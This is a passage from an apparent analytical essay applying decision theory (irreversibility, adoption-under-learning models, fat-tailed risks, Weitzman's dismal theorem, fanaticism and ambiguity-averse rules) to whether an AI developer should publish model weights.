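So far we have assumed that news is useful only to a developer who has held back. Now suppose that a developer who has published the weights can still pay 1.2 for a countermeasure that would prevent all the harm, such as helping software vendors fix flaws in their products. The rest of the setup is the original example with a single period, except that the credence in the high value is 15% and waiting for news would halve the benefit of release.

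If no news is coming, the developer should withhold the model, because release is worth −0.285 without the countermeasure and 1 − 1.2 = −0.2 with it. If perfect news will arrive soon after release, and before any misuse, the developer can release now and use the countermeasure only if the risk turns out to be high. That is worth 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × (−0.2) = 0.735, while withholding the model until the news arrives is worth only 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.34. The prospect of learning therefore changes the best choice from withholding to immediate, irreversible release.

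Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gave a condition that distinguishes these cases. Let G(c) be the advantage of taking the irreversible step now over holding back, assuming the developer makes the best later choice in either case. Better information spreads out the developer's later beliefs without changing their average. By Jensen's inequality, this lowers the average of G if G is concave in beliefs, which favours caution, and raises it if G is convex, which favours the irreversible step. In Epstein's version, the first step can be any size, and G is the value of making it slightly larger.

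In the land problem, no decisions remain after the irreversible step, so the value of having taken it is linear in c. The value of having held back is convex because a choice remains. The first value minus the second is therefore concave, which gives the irreversibility effect. With the countermeasure, the publisher still has a choice after release. G is then neither concave nor convex, so the answer depends on the numbers.

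Later work disagrees about how often the effect fails. *Option Value and Flexibility* shows that whether the effect holds is ambiguous in general, and identifies the forms of model for which the answer is clear. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, and that it always holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker with more flexibility. The countermeasure example does not meet this condition, because the news is worth 0.935 to a developer who has published and 0.34 to one who has held back.

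Publishing weights usually seems closer to the land problem. A developer can help defenders after publication, but a single countermeasure rarely prevents all the harm, and the developer may learn of a danger from the first attack.

### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology such as generative AI when people might misuse it. The model concerns adoption across many sectors rather than one developer's release, but the problem has the same structure. The planner in the model is risk-neutral and cares about total output minus damages.

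The new technology improves faster than the old one. With probability μ, it will turn out to have many harmful uses, which counts as a disaster. In that case, the disaster arrives at a constant rate λ per year. Each sector using the technology when the disaster arrives has a probability η of being unable to switch back to the old one. Damages differ between sectors and grow in proportion to the technology's quality, since a more capable system does more harm when misused.

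The planner learns simply by watching the calendar. Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of a disaster that would take 20 years on average to arrive. That chance falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40.

A sector should adopt the technology once its damages, as a multiple of the new technology's quality, are below a threshold L:

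L = α + (ρ − g_N) × [(α − e^(−q))/(μλη) − e^(−q)/(ρ − g_O)].

Here α is the new technology's productivity in the sector, e^(−q) is the quality of the old technology relative to the new one, ρ is the discount rate, and g_N and g_O are the growth rates of the new and old technologies. The gain from using the new technology today is α − e^(−q), which is divided by μλη, the rate at which a sector can expect to become trapped. As μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one, L rises, and sectors with larger possible damages can adopt it too.

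Adoption is therefore gradual. If every sector adopted at once and the disaster happened, many could not switch back. By starting with the least dangerous sectors, the planner gets some of the benefit while learning whether the rest are safe. In the paper's numerical example, damages range from one to five times a sector's output, and half of the sectors cannot switch back. If the new technology grows at 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, the formula implies that 3% of sectors will have adopted it after 20 years and 78% after 40.

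Faster progress can lengthen the wait before adoption, because future damages also grow faster and a short delay sacrifices little output compared with the large output still to come. At a growth rate of 3.8%, adoption is only about 30% after 40 years and takes almost 60 years to complete. This result depends heavily on the assumption that damages grow with quality. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) shows that if damages stay fixed at their initial size, adoption is much faster and speeds up with the growth rate. The 40- and 60-year figures are best read as illustrations, because small changes in the assumptions change them greatly.

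The model also shows that the mean is not enough when the size of the damages is uncertain. Any chance of large damages then lengthens the best delay, even if expected damages are small. This holds even though the planner is risk-neutral, because waiting makes it possible to avoid a bad outcome.

### Gans's model

Gans (2024) argued in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* that the case for delay depends on how people learn about harms. In the first of the model's two periods, a planner chooses a level of adoption x between 0 and 1, gains b for each unit, and loses d for each unit if the technology is harmful, with d larger than b. The prior probability of harm is μ. If the technology is harmful, the planner finds out with probability x, so the planner learns nothing without adopting it.

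When adoption is reversible, the planner should adopt fully or not at all. Full adoption is worth b − μd in the first period and reveals the truth, so the planner continues only if the technology is safe. If δ is the weight on the second period, the total is b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b, which is positive when

μ < (1 + δ)b/(d + δb).

The January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the payoffs in it imply a plus sign. Without learning, the limit would be b/d. In the two-period running example, b is 0.45, d is 3.95 and δ is 1, so learning raises the limit from 11.4% to 20.5%. Between these two limits, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to find out whether the technology is safe.

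This case is weaker when adoption is irreversible, because the planner can learn of the harm but cannot stop it. The prospect of learning may lead a planner who would otherwise have adopted fully to start with less, and one who was slightly too pessimistic to adopt to start with a little, as an experiment. In the running example, with 10% credence in the high value, the best first step is to adopt for 58% of uses. Some adoption remains worthwhile up to a credence of about 13.4%, a much smaller extension than in the reversible case.

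### What divides them

The two models differ mainly in whether learning requires use. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that news arrives at the same rate however many sectors adopt the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". They defend this simplification as not unreasonable, since people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that learning from use might justify experiments. Gans accepts that lab learning never speeds up adoption, and that it slows adoption when adoption is irreversible and the planner is optimistic.

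For a model release, both assumptions are partly true. Laboratory tests can show whether the model helps someone write working malware, but not whether a group wants to use it for that or how many amateurs would persist after their first attempt failed. A developer should therefore ask which unknown produces the high value of p. More testing before release is the natural remedy if the unknown is the model's ability, but it may reveal very little if the unknown is how possible attackers would behave.

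The form of release then matters as much as its date. The table gives the values in the two-period example if the developer can avoid all later harm by shutting down a hosted service after the first period.

| Plan | 10% credence in high value, news comes with time | 10% credence, news comes only through use | 15% credence, news comes with time | 15% credence, news comes only through use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
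| Publish the weights now | 0.110 | 0.110 | −0.285 | −0.285 |
| Withhold for one period, then choose | 0.405 | 0.055 | 0.383 | 0 |
| Offer a hosted service now, then choose | 0.460 | 0.460 | 0.240 | 0.240 |

Publishing the weights at once is never the best plan here. At 10% credence, the hosted service is best whether the developer learns about the risk through use or simply by waiting, because the service provides a benefit in the meantime. At 15%, the service loses 0.143 on average in the first period. It is still the best choice if only use can reveal the risk, but waiting is better if it would provide the same information.

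The figures somewhat overstate the advantage of hosting. They leave out users whom a hosted service cannot reach and the possibility that an attack in the first period does permanent damage before the developer can respond.

A limited trial can reduce the expected loss. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) models a developer who gives a product to some users before deciding whether to release it to everyone. The probability of learning about the risks is (m/κ)^a, where m is the number of users in the trial, κ is the number that would make learning certain, and a is less than 1. If a is 0.25, a trial with 1% of the necessary users still has a 32% chance of producing the information. The paper cites Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as a trial of this kind. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024)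 also recommends small experiments over a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage.

But a hosted trial is less informative about published weights, because its users face safeguards that anyone with the weights could remove, and a careful attacker may wait for a copy that nobody monitors. Suppose the trial flags only 20% of models whose weights would be high-risk, and still flags 10% of the others. It then raises the value of the original decision from 0.11 to only 0.169, whereas the better test raises it to 0.589. If the trial raises no flag, the credence in the high value is still 9%, compared with 2.4% if the better test raises none. Developers who plan to publish weights should therefore test a version without safeguards, fine-tuned by people trying to make it dangerous.

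Developers can also learn from each other's releases. If a comparable open model has been in circulation for a year, a developer who waits can see how people have used it without adding to the risk. But some developer has to release first, and Gans points out that people tend to produce too little learning when it benefits others in this way. The first developer also cannot withdraw published weights if it learns that people are misusing them.

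## Fat-tailed probabilities and fat-tailed damages

A fat tail can affect a release decision through the misuse probability or through the size of the harm. If the misuse probability is fat-tailed, its mean is still enough to make a single decision, although it may be very hard to estimate. Expected harm can be infinite when the size of the harm is fat-tailed.

Definitions of a fat tail vary. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) defines it as a tail whose probability falls more slowly than exponentially. Nothing with an upper limit has a fat tail by that definition, so a misuse probability, which cannot exceed 1, never does. Conte and Kelly (2021) reserve the term for tails that fall as a power of the size of the event. Whether extreme values dominate or destabilise the mean matters more for a release decision than which definition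 is used, and they can do either even when there is an upper limit.

### When the tail supplies most of the mean probability

Suppose a developer's belief about the misuse probability p is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a normal bell curve. The median is 1 in 100,000 and the standard deviation σ of the natural logarithm is 2. The developer is then 90% confident that p lies between about 1 in 2.7 million and 1 in 3,700. The mean is

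median × e^(σ²/2) = 0.00001 × e² ≈ 0.000074,

or about 1 in 13,500. This is 7.4 times the median. The top 1% of the distribution supplies about 37% of the mean and the top 10% supplies 76%, while the whole bottom half supplies only 2%.

The decision therefore depends on the part of the distribution that the developer knows least about. If the break-even probability is 1 in 10,000, the developer should release the model when σ is 2 but withhold it when σ is 2.15, because the mean is then just above 1 in 10,000. This change in σ leaves the median the same and moves the top of the 90% range only from 1 in 3,700 to 1 in 2,900. Few people could say which of those two figures better describes their own uncertainty.

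A developer who estimates such a mean from one small sample will probably get a figure that is too low. Suppose the developer draws ten values of p at random from a computer model of the risk and averages them. There is a 90% chance that none of the ten comes from the top 1% of the distribution, and samples that miss the top 1% average only 63% of the true mean. The other samples average about four and a half times the true mean, so the method is right on average over many samples.

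A clean record is also only weak evidence that the mean is low. If 1,000 unrelated models had misuse probabilities drawn from this distribution, there would be a 93% chance that none of them led to serious misuse. If the mean were ten times as high, the chance would still be 48%.

Unlikely outcomes can dominate an average in practice too. Quiggin (2018), in *Why extremely unlikely climate events matter*, estimates that around half or more of the expected welfare loss from climate change comes from outcomes with a probability of 5% or less, which climate scientists call "extremely unlikely".

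### Harm without an upper limit

The Pareto distribution is the usual example of a fat tail in the size of a harm. If the smallest possible harm is 1, the probability that the harm H is greater than h is

P(H > h) = h^(−a).

A smaller exponent a gives a fatter tail. The mean is a/(a − 1) if a is above 1, and infinite otherwise.

| Exponent a | Median harm | Mean with no cap | Mean if harm is capped at 10 billion | Mean if harm is capped at 100 billion |
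|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| 1.01 | 2.0 | 101 | 22 | 23 |
| 1 | 2 | Infinite | 24 | 26 |
| 0.5 | 4 | Infinite | 200,000 | 632,000 |

If harm is measured in deaths, 10 billion is slightly more than the world's population. At an exponent of 1.01, most of the uncapped mean comes from attacks that would kill more people than exist. At an exponent of 0.5, only one attack in 1,000 causes harm above one million, but those attacks account for over 99% of the mean even with the lower cap.

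An infinite mean harm does not always rule out release once the harm is capped. Suppose a release has a benefit of 1 and a misuse probability of 1%, so it is worthwhile if the mean harm is below 100. At an exponent of 1, the mean with a cap of C is 1 + ln C, which reaches 100 only when C is about 10⁴³, so the developer should release the model under any physically plausible cap. At an exponent of 0.5, the mean reaches 100 at a cap of only about 2,550, so the developer should withhold the model unless the worst possible harm is smaller than that.

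Without a cap on harm, expected utility may fail to rank releasing a model against withholding it. Withholding usually leaves some chance of a similar attack by other means, so if release has infinite expected harm, withholding usually does too. The marginal risk of release is the difference between the two, which is then undefined.

### The dismal theorem

Weitzman argued that ordinary statistical uncertainty can make the expected loss from a catastrophe infinite. His result, the dismal theorem, is about climate change, but the argument applies to any catastrophe of unknown scale that could destroy nearly everything people have.

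Let C be future consumption, meaning what people can still enjoy after any disaster, with today's level set at 1. Weitzman works with its logarithm, y = ln C, which is 0 if nothing changes and a large negative number if society collapses. He writes

y = μ + sZ,

where μ is the known average, Z is a random shock and s is a scale parameter that determines how violent the shocks are. Nobody knows s, so people have to estimate it from a finite number n of past observations.

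Weitzman's decision-maker starts with a prior on s proportional to s^(−k), a form that does not depend on the units of measurement. Averaging over s after n observations gives a predictive distribution for y whose tail falls only as a power, |y|^(−(n+k)). If the shocks are normal, this is a Student-t distribution, which looks much like a normal curve in the middle but has fatter tails. With ten observations and k = 1, the chance that y is more than five sample standard deviations below its average is about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million if s were known to equal the sample standard deviation.

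Weitzman also assumes strong risk aversion. He uses the utility function C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures risk aversion and is often set at 2. At η = 2, an extra unit of consumption is worth four times as much to people who have lost half their consumption, and 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99% of it.

The amount of consumption people should give up today to have one more unit for certain in the future is β × E[e^(−ηy)], where β is the weight they put on the future. If s is known and the shocks are normal, this amount is finite. With η = 2, μ = 0 and β = 1, it equals e^(2s²), which is 7.4 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2 and about 80 trillion when s is 4. With ten observations and k = 1, credence in large values of s falls roughly as s^(−11). Doubling s from 2 to 4 therefore divides the credence by about 2,000 but multiplies the amount by more than 20 billion. The average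 over s is infinite for any finite number of observations.

Weitzman makes the answer finite by assuming a floor below which consumption cannot fall. He derives the floor from the value society places on its survival, based on what it would pay to reduce the risk of its destruction. If that value is 100 times annual consumption, in line with estimates for an individual life, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption, and if it is 1,000 times, the floor is about 0.1%. The amount people should give up today rises without limit as that value does.

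All of this is consistent with expected-utility theory. Averaging over s gives a single probability for each level of consumption, just as averaging over p gives a single probability of misuse. But a wider distribution for s makes the worst levels more likely, so one cannot replace s with its mean. Weitzman suggests that, for open-ended catastrophes, this may explain, without a separate assumption of ambiguity aversion, why people dislike unknown risks.

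### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, distinguishes weak from strong tail dominance. Suppose a city is setting a minimum distance between buildings and a geological fault. It first plans for earthquakes that happen once in 100 years, then for those that happen once in 1,000 years, and so on. Under weak tail dominance, considering rarer earthquakes changes the best distance, but the distance approaches a limit. Under strong tail dominance, the best distance keeps growing, so there is no best policy. A developer deciding on a release can run the same check by raising the worst harm in the analysis step by step to see whether the decision changes.

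Nordhaus shows that a fat tail is not enough for strong dominance. If the probability density of consumption near zero is proportional to c^m, expected utility is finite when relative risk aversion, η, is less than m + 2. The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is finite only when η is less than m + 1. Weitzman's conclusion therefore needs a very fat tail, very strong risk aversion, or some of both.

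To see how fat real tails are, Nordhaus examined falls in output per head over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The value of an extra unit of consumption is finite if the Pareto exponent is greater than η, which is typically about 2. The exponent for all the disasters was 4.22, well above that. But for falls of more than 70%, which are closest to a catastrophe, it was only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75, so it was less than one standard error above 2. The data are therefore only weak evidence against strong dominance, and a new kind of disaster might not resemble the old ones.

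Another objection is that Weitzman's utility function, with η above 1, falls to minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus points out that a society with this function would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid that could leave it with nothing, however unlikely it was to hit. Real societies accept some tiny risk of ruin if removing it costs too much.

The theorem also does not include the effect of any policy on the loss. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid so large that nothing could stop it. The expected loss may be infinite, but it should not affect what anyone does. Similarly, the only risk that counts in deciding whether to release a model is the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds.

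### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman (2009) had already answered an earlier version of this critique in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*. He accepts that nobody would pay an infinite amount and that the infinity is easy to remove, for example by cutting off the tail. But the result is then a large finite number that depends on where and how one cuts the tail.

Weitzman is right if the tail is fat enough. In the Pareto table, raising the cap from 10 billion to 100 billion more than triples the mean at an exponent of 0.5, but raises it by only about a tenth at an exponent of 1. A developer who does not know the exponent therefore cannot tell how much the cap affects the mean.

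Even when losses are capped, the tail can pull the mean far above most of the distribution. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Frank (2017) reports the economist Simon Dietz's estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, using a model that caps losses at 99% of consumption. In one scenario, the 5th percentile was $4.49, the mean was $224 and the 95th percentile was $335.

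Weitzman also doubted that people could wait for signs of disaster and then change course, because about 35% of any carbon dioxide they add to the air is still there after 100 years. Developers who publish a model's weights face the same difficulty, because they can't recall the copies others have downloaded.

Nordhaus concluded in the published version of his critique, *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), that there is no universal rule for when cost-benefit analysis applies.

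### Keeping expected harm finite

Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, reviewed the criticisms and found that most of them apply only to Weitzman's model. For example, several economists had argued that an infinite value for the first unit of saving is harmless, because the value drops once people have saved a reasonable amount. Millner replied that this assumes people can move consumption to the future with certainty. If their spending only makes a catastrophe less likely, the expected loss may remain infinite however much they spend.

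Critics had also questioned the prior. Millner notes that maximum entropy, another standard method, gives a prior that falls exponentially instead of as a power of s. This makes the tail of the predictive distribution thinner, but the expectation in the example with normal shocks is still infinite, because e^(2s²) grows faster than any exponential prior falls.

Millner agrees with the objection to the utility function. One alternative adds a constant ν to consumption inside the function, so that utility stays finite when consumption is zero. In Millner's example with a very fat tail, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduces the value of a certain unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Above 1, the choice of ν makes little difference. The analyst still has to justify the choice of ν, which means deciding how bad a complete catastrophe would be.

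If utility is bounded, sufficiently improbable outcomes cannot change which option is better, but how improbable they must be depends on the bound. In the running example, release is worth +0.11. If losses cannot exceed 1 million, an overlooked outcome can reverse the decision only if its probability is above about 1 in 9 million. If the limit is 1 billion, a probability of 1 in 9 billion could be enough.

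Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues (2011), in *Weitzman meets Nordhaus*, worked out which utility functions are safe. Expected utility is finite for every possible distribution only if utility is bounded. The value of a sure future unit needs a further condition, which concerns absolute risk aversion, or how sharply the utility function bends relative to its slope. Under common assumptions about risk aversion, the value is always finite if and only if the total absolute risk aversion between zero and some positive level of consumption is finite. Weitzman's function fails this test. Two functions that pass are

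1 − e^(−βx) and 1 − (λ/(x + λ))^κ,

where x is consumption per head and β, λ and κ are positive constants. Ikefuji and colleagues call the second one Pareto utility.

They then put Pareto utility into a simplified version of Nordhaus's climate model. At their highest level of uncertainty, replacing a normal distribution with a Student-t lowered the best level of investment by less than 0.5% and hardly affected the best cut in emissions. The amount of uncertainty mattered much more. Going from no uncertainty to the highest level raised the best level of investment by about 25% and slightly reduced the best cut in emissions.

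This stability depends on the constants chosen for the function, which make losing all consumption only about nine times as bad as losing half of it. Someone who thinks the end of civilisation would be thousands of times worse would have to choose other constants, and might get a much less stable policy.

Millner shows that total welfare can fall without limit even when every individual's utility is bounded, if the population includes enough extremely risk-averse people.

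### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Unbounded harm is a problem even when every expected value is finite, because a harm with any nonzero probability can outweigh the benefit of a release if the harm is large enough. Suppose a release has a benefit of 1 and a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of causing a harm of 10¹⁶. The expected harm is 10, so the developer should withhold the model.

Philosophers call this fanaticism. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) states it for harms as well as benefits. For harms, it says that any bad outcome is less bad than a tiny chance of some sufficiently extreme disaster. Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as 1 in 1 million.

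In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show why fanaticism is hard to avoid. In their example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life, and the devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each later trade multiplies the number of years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks good, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of living any longer.

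The same argument works for harms. A 99.9% chance of ten million deaths seems worse than a certainty of one million, and a slightly smaller chance of 100 million seems worse still. If every such step makes things worse, a minute chance of an enormous number of deaths is worse than a million certain deaths. To avoid this conclusion, one must either deny that "worse than" is transitive or hold that at some point a slightly lower probability outweighs any increase in the harm. Beckstead and Thomas call this second view timidity.

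In expected-value theory, timidity about harms means limiting how bad an outcome can be. If no outcome can be worse than 1 billion units of harm, a 1 in 10¹⁵ chance of disaster adds at most one millionth of a unit to the expected harm, and the developer can release the model. But a limit on the total badness of the world makes choices depend on remote events, such as how much people suffered in ancient Egypt.

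For example, suppose the badness of a total harm of H throughout history is H/(H + 1,000). With no earlier harm, a certain harm of 100 would add 0.091 to the badness and a 10% chance of a harm of 5,000 would add 0.083, so the gamble would be better. With 10,000 of earlier harm, the certain harm would add 0.0008 and the gamble 0.0028, so the certain harm would be better. A developer should not need to study ancient history to choose between them. Wilkinson considers implications like this worse than fanaticism.

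In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* traces the idea to the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in 1714 as an answer to the St Petersburg gamble.

Deciding which probabilities to ignore is difficult. Suppose the threshold is 1 in 1 million, and 1,000 groups each have a separate 1 in 10 million chance of misusing a model. The developer could ignore every group, although the chance that at least one misuses the model is about 1 in 10,000. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that a person who ignores a risk will not care whether it becomes much smaller, or whether the possible outcome becomes much worse. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise rule for ignoring small probabilities leads either to fanatical choices of its own or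 to circular preferences.

Accepting fanaticism also has drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas show that it makes any chance of an infinite harm, however small, worse than any finite harm. Fanatical theories also tend to determine the decision when people are unsure which theory to believe. If a board gives even 1% credence to a theory on which harm is unbounded, and averages across its theories by expected utility, that theory will dominate the average whenever the possible harm is large enough.

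Most risks from a release are not this small. The mean of 1 in 13,500 in the lognormal example is an ordinary risk, and Quiggin points out that people routinely insure against events with a probability below 5%. Rethink Priorities' *an epistemic defense of rounding down* argues that there are sometimes good reasons to round a very low probability down to zero. But uncertainty about an estimate can also be a reason to raise it. Suppose a developer calculates a misuse probability of 1 in 10¹⁵, but there is a 1% chance that the calculation is wrong and the true figure is 1 in 1,000. The mean probability is then about 1 in 100,000, ten billion times the calculated figure.

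## Decision rules that are not linear in probability

Under expected utility, a release has the same value whether its misuse probability is well measured or a rough guess with the same mean. Many people would rather face the well-measured risk, and decision theorists have devised rules that allow for this. In the running example, release is worth either +0.9 or −7, and +0.11 on average, so an expected-utility maximiser releases the model. Some other rules recommend withholding it, but each of them violates an axiom of expected-utility theory.

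### Maxmin expected utility

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, consider a person who has too little information to settle on one probability distribution. This person keeps a set C of distributions, works out the expected utility of an act under each of them, and judges the act by the lowest result:

V(f) = min E_P[u(f)], over all P in C,

where f is the act and u is utility. The best act is the one with the highest minimum.

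For the developer, C contains the misuse probabilities 0.01% and 0.8%. Release is therefore worth −7 and withholding is worth 0, so the developer should withhold the model. If the developer instead knew that the probability was 0.089%, which is the mean in the first case, C would contain only that value and release would be worth +0.11, so the developer should release the model.

A maxmin developer releases a model only if every misuse probability in the set is below the break-even probability. The developer's credences in those probabilities don't affect the decision. Release would still be worth −7 under maxmin if the credence in the high value were 1 in 1,000 instead of 10%.

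Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken the independence axiom to allow for hedging. In their version, a preference between two acts must survive mixing both with a third act only if the third gives the same prospects whatever the facts turn out to be. In Baron's urn example, choosing the winning colour by coin flip gave an even chance of winning whatever the urn's mix of colours. Someone indifferent between betting on red and on black might reasonably prefer the coin flip to either bet, but the original axiom would rule this out.

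They add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, under which mixing two equally good acts never makes a person worse off. Together with some standard assumptions, these axioms are equivalent to the maxmin formula.

### The smooth ambiguity model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making Under Ambiguity*, keep the credences. Their decision-maker values an act at

V(f) = Σ wᵢ × φ(EUᵢ),

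where EUᵢ is the act's expected utility if the i-th probability is correct, wᵢ is the credence in that probability and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ is concave, the person dislikes mean-preserving spreads in the expected utilities, which is how Klibanoff and colleagues define ambiguity aversion.

One version uses φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where a larger a means stronger aversion. To express the result in units of utility, we can find the certain amount that would be just as good as release:

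−(1/a) × ln(0.9 × e^(−0.9a) + 0.1 × e^(7a)).

This value is about +0.05 when a is 0.02, so the developer should release the model. When a is 0.1, it is −0.24, so the developer should withhold the model. The decision switches from release to withholding when a is about 0.036. As a grows, the value approaches −7, and Klibanoff and colleagues describe maxmin as the extreme case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

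These differences are small compared with the doubt about the credences. Setting a to 0.1 has the same effect on the value of release as keeping expected utility and raising the credence in the high value from 10% to 14.4%.

The right value of a also depends on the stakes. If the benefit and the harm were both ten times as large, expected utility would still favour release, at +1.1, and its break-even probability would be the same. A developer with an a of 0.02, however, would now value release at −7.3 and withhold the model.

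The smooth model gives up the reduction of compound lotteries, so the person does not multiply the probabilities of the two stages together. They treat a 10% credence that the risk is high as less reliable information than a 10% chance in a lottery, and are therefore more cautious about it. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, reached the same formula by weakening both the sure-thing principle and independence.

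Without reduction, the value of release depends on how the developer describes the uncertainty. For example, the developer might describe a misuse probability of 0.089% as a probability that is 1 if certain events occur and 0 otherwise, as in the hidden-bell example. Release is then worth about −648 under the smooth model with a = 0.02.

Denti and Pomatto study a special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probability. The spread would then cover only the possible long-run frequencies of misuse. This works well for an urn, which people can draw from repeatedly, but it is much less clear what would count as repeating the release of a particular model.

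### Risk-weighted utility

The philosopher Lara Buchak proposed a rule that can depart from expected utility even when every probability is known. For an act with two outcomes, the value is

worse outcome + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better outcome − worse outcome),

where r is a function that rises from 0 to 1. With more outcomes, one starts from the worst and adds each improvement, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak's reasoning is that a person may care about how an act's outcomes are spread between the worst and the best, as well as about their average.

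If r(x) = x, this is expected utility. A cautious person might use r(x) = x². In the running example, release leads to +1 with a probability of 99.911% and to −999 otherwise, so it is worth

−999 + 0.99911² × 1,000 = −0.78.

The developer should withhold the model. This r roughly doubles the weight of a small chance of disaster, which lowers the break-even probability from 0.1% to 0.05%.

Buchak's rule drops independence and the sure-thing principle but is compatible with the reduction of compound lotteries. The spread of possible misuse probabilities therefore matters only if the developer applies the rule in two stages, first to value release at each possible probability and then to combine those values. The two-stage calculation gives release a value of −2.19.

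The table compares the rules for four distributions with the same mean. In the last three rows, the developer has 90% credence in the lower value and 10% in the higher one. The risk-weighted column assumes reduction and r(x) = x².

| Possible misuse probabilities | Expected utility | Maxmin | Smooth, a = 0.02 | Smooth, a = 0.1 | Risk-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.089% only | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
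| 0.088% or 0.098% | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| 0.08% or 0.17% | 0.11 | −0.70 | 0.11 | 0.11 | −0.78 |
| 0.01% or 0.8% | 0.11 | −7.00 | 0.05 | −0.24 | −0.78 |

### Refusing free information

Maxmin and the smooth model can both account for the choices people make in Ellsberg's urn experiments, but that does not make those choices rational. Al-Najjar and Weinstein, in *The ambiguity aversion literature*, argue that anyone who accepts these choices as rational must also accept behaviour that most economists would find absurd, such as avoiding information or giving weight to sunk costs.

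In a variant of the running example, a maxmin developer could come to avoid information. Suppose long experience shows that exactly 10% of models like this one have the high misuse probability. That figure is unambiguous, so the maxmin developer values release at +0.11, like everyone else. Someone then offers a free test that shows a blue light for half of all models and a green light for the other half. All the high-risk models show the same colour, but nobody knows which.

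If that colour is blue, a blue light means a 20% chance that the model is high-risk and a green light means no chance. If it is green, the reverse is true. So whichever light comes on, the developer knows only that the chance that the model is high-risk is either 0 or 20%. The worst case is 0.9 − 7.9 × 0.2 = −0.68, so the developer withholds the model.

Before the test, the developer planned to release the model whatever the light showed. A developer who foresees the change of mind would give up as much as 0.11 to avoid seeing the light. An expected-utility maximiser who thinks both colours equally likely would still put the chance at 10% and release the model. Many users of the smooth model would also go ahead with the release, since the reversal happens only if a is above about 0.36.

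Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider found a partial remedy for maxmin in 2003. If the developer knows in advance what kind of news will come and when, it can start from a larger "rectangular" set of distributions, which allows every combination of the possible beliefs after each result. Its later choices will then match its plans. But in this example, the developer would have to ignore the one figure it knew for certain. The larger set includes the possibility that the chance is 20% after either light, so the developer would withhold the model from the start.

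Other defenders replied that people may stand by ambiguity-averse choices after reflection, and that the models help explain real economic behaviour. Klibanoff and colleagues had already called the normative case debatable, but held that many people would feel justified in violating the sure-thing principle when unsure of the odds. In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credited the founders of this literature with exposing a real weakness in Bayesian methods, which do not explain what makes a belief reasonable.

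Some decision rules that are not linear in probability can make evidence about misuse unwelcome to a developer. Such a rule gives the developer a reason to test its models less, which is the opposite of what most advocates of caution want.

### Choosing the set

A maxmin developer also has to decide which probabilities to include in the set. If the highest is 0.09%, release is worth +0.1, but if the highest is 0.11%, it is worth −0.1. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set from preferences a person already has, so it does not help a board that is still deciding what it prefers.

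Klibanoff and colleagues add that the set mixes beliefs with attitudes. If one developer uses a wider set than another, the first may know less about the risk or may just be more cautious. The smooth model separates the two by representing beliefs with credences and attitudes with φ. Epstein later used thought experiments to question this separation, and Klibanoff and colleagues replied in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* that their model handles them without difficulty.

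Even so, someone has to choose φ, and a person's choices between gambles with known odds will not reveal it. *Uncertainty Aversion with Second-Order Utilities and Probabilities* presents a related model in which people may be more averse to gambles whose probabilities are more ambiguous. Their choices between gambles with known odds could then give the wrong measure of caution for real decisions.

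Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, sees promise in a less extreme rule called α-maxmin. It takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected utilities, with weight α on the worst. Farber likes it because officials would need to answer only three questions: what the best plausible case is, what the worst plausible case is, and how pessimistic to be.

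In the running example, release is worth 0.9 × (1 − α) − 7α, which is positive if α is below 11.4%. This threshold equals the break-even credence in the higher misuse probability. With two possible probabilities, choosing α is therefore arithmetically the same as choosing a credence, though officials may find pessimism easier to discuss than probability.

### Deciding for the public

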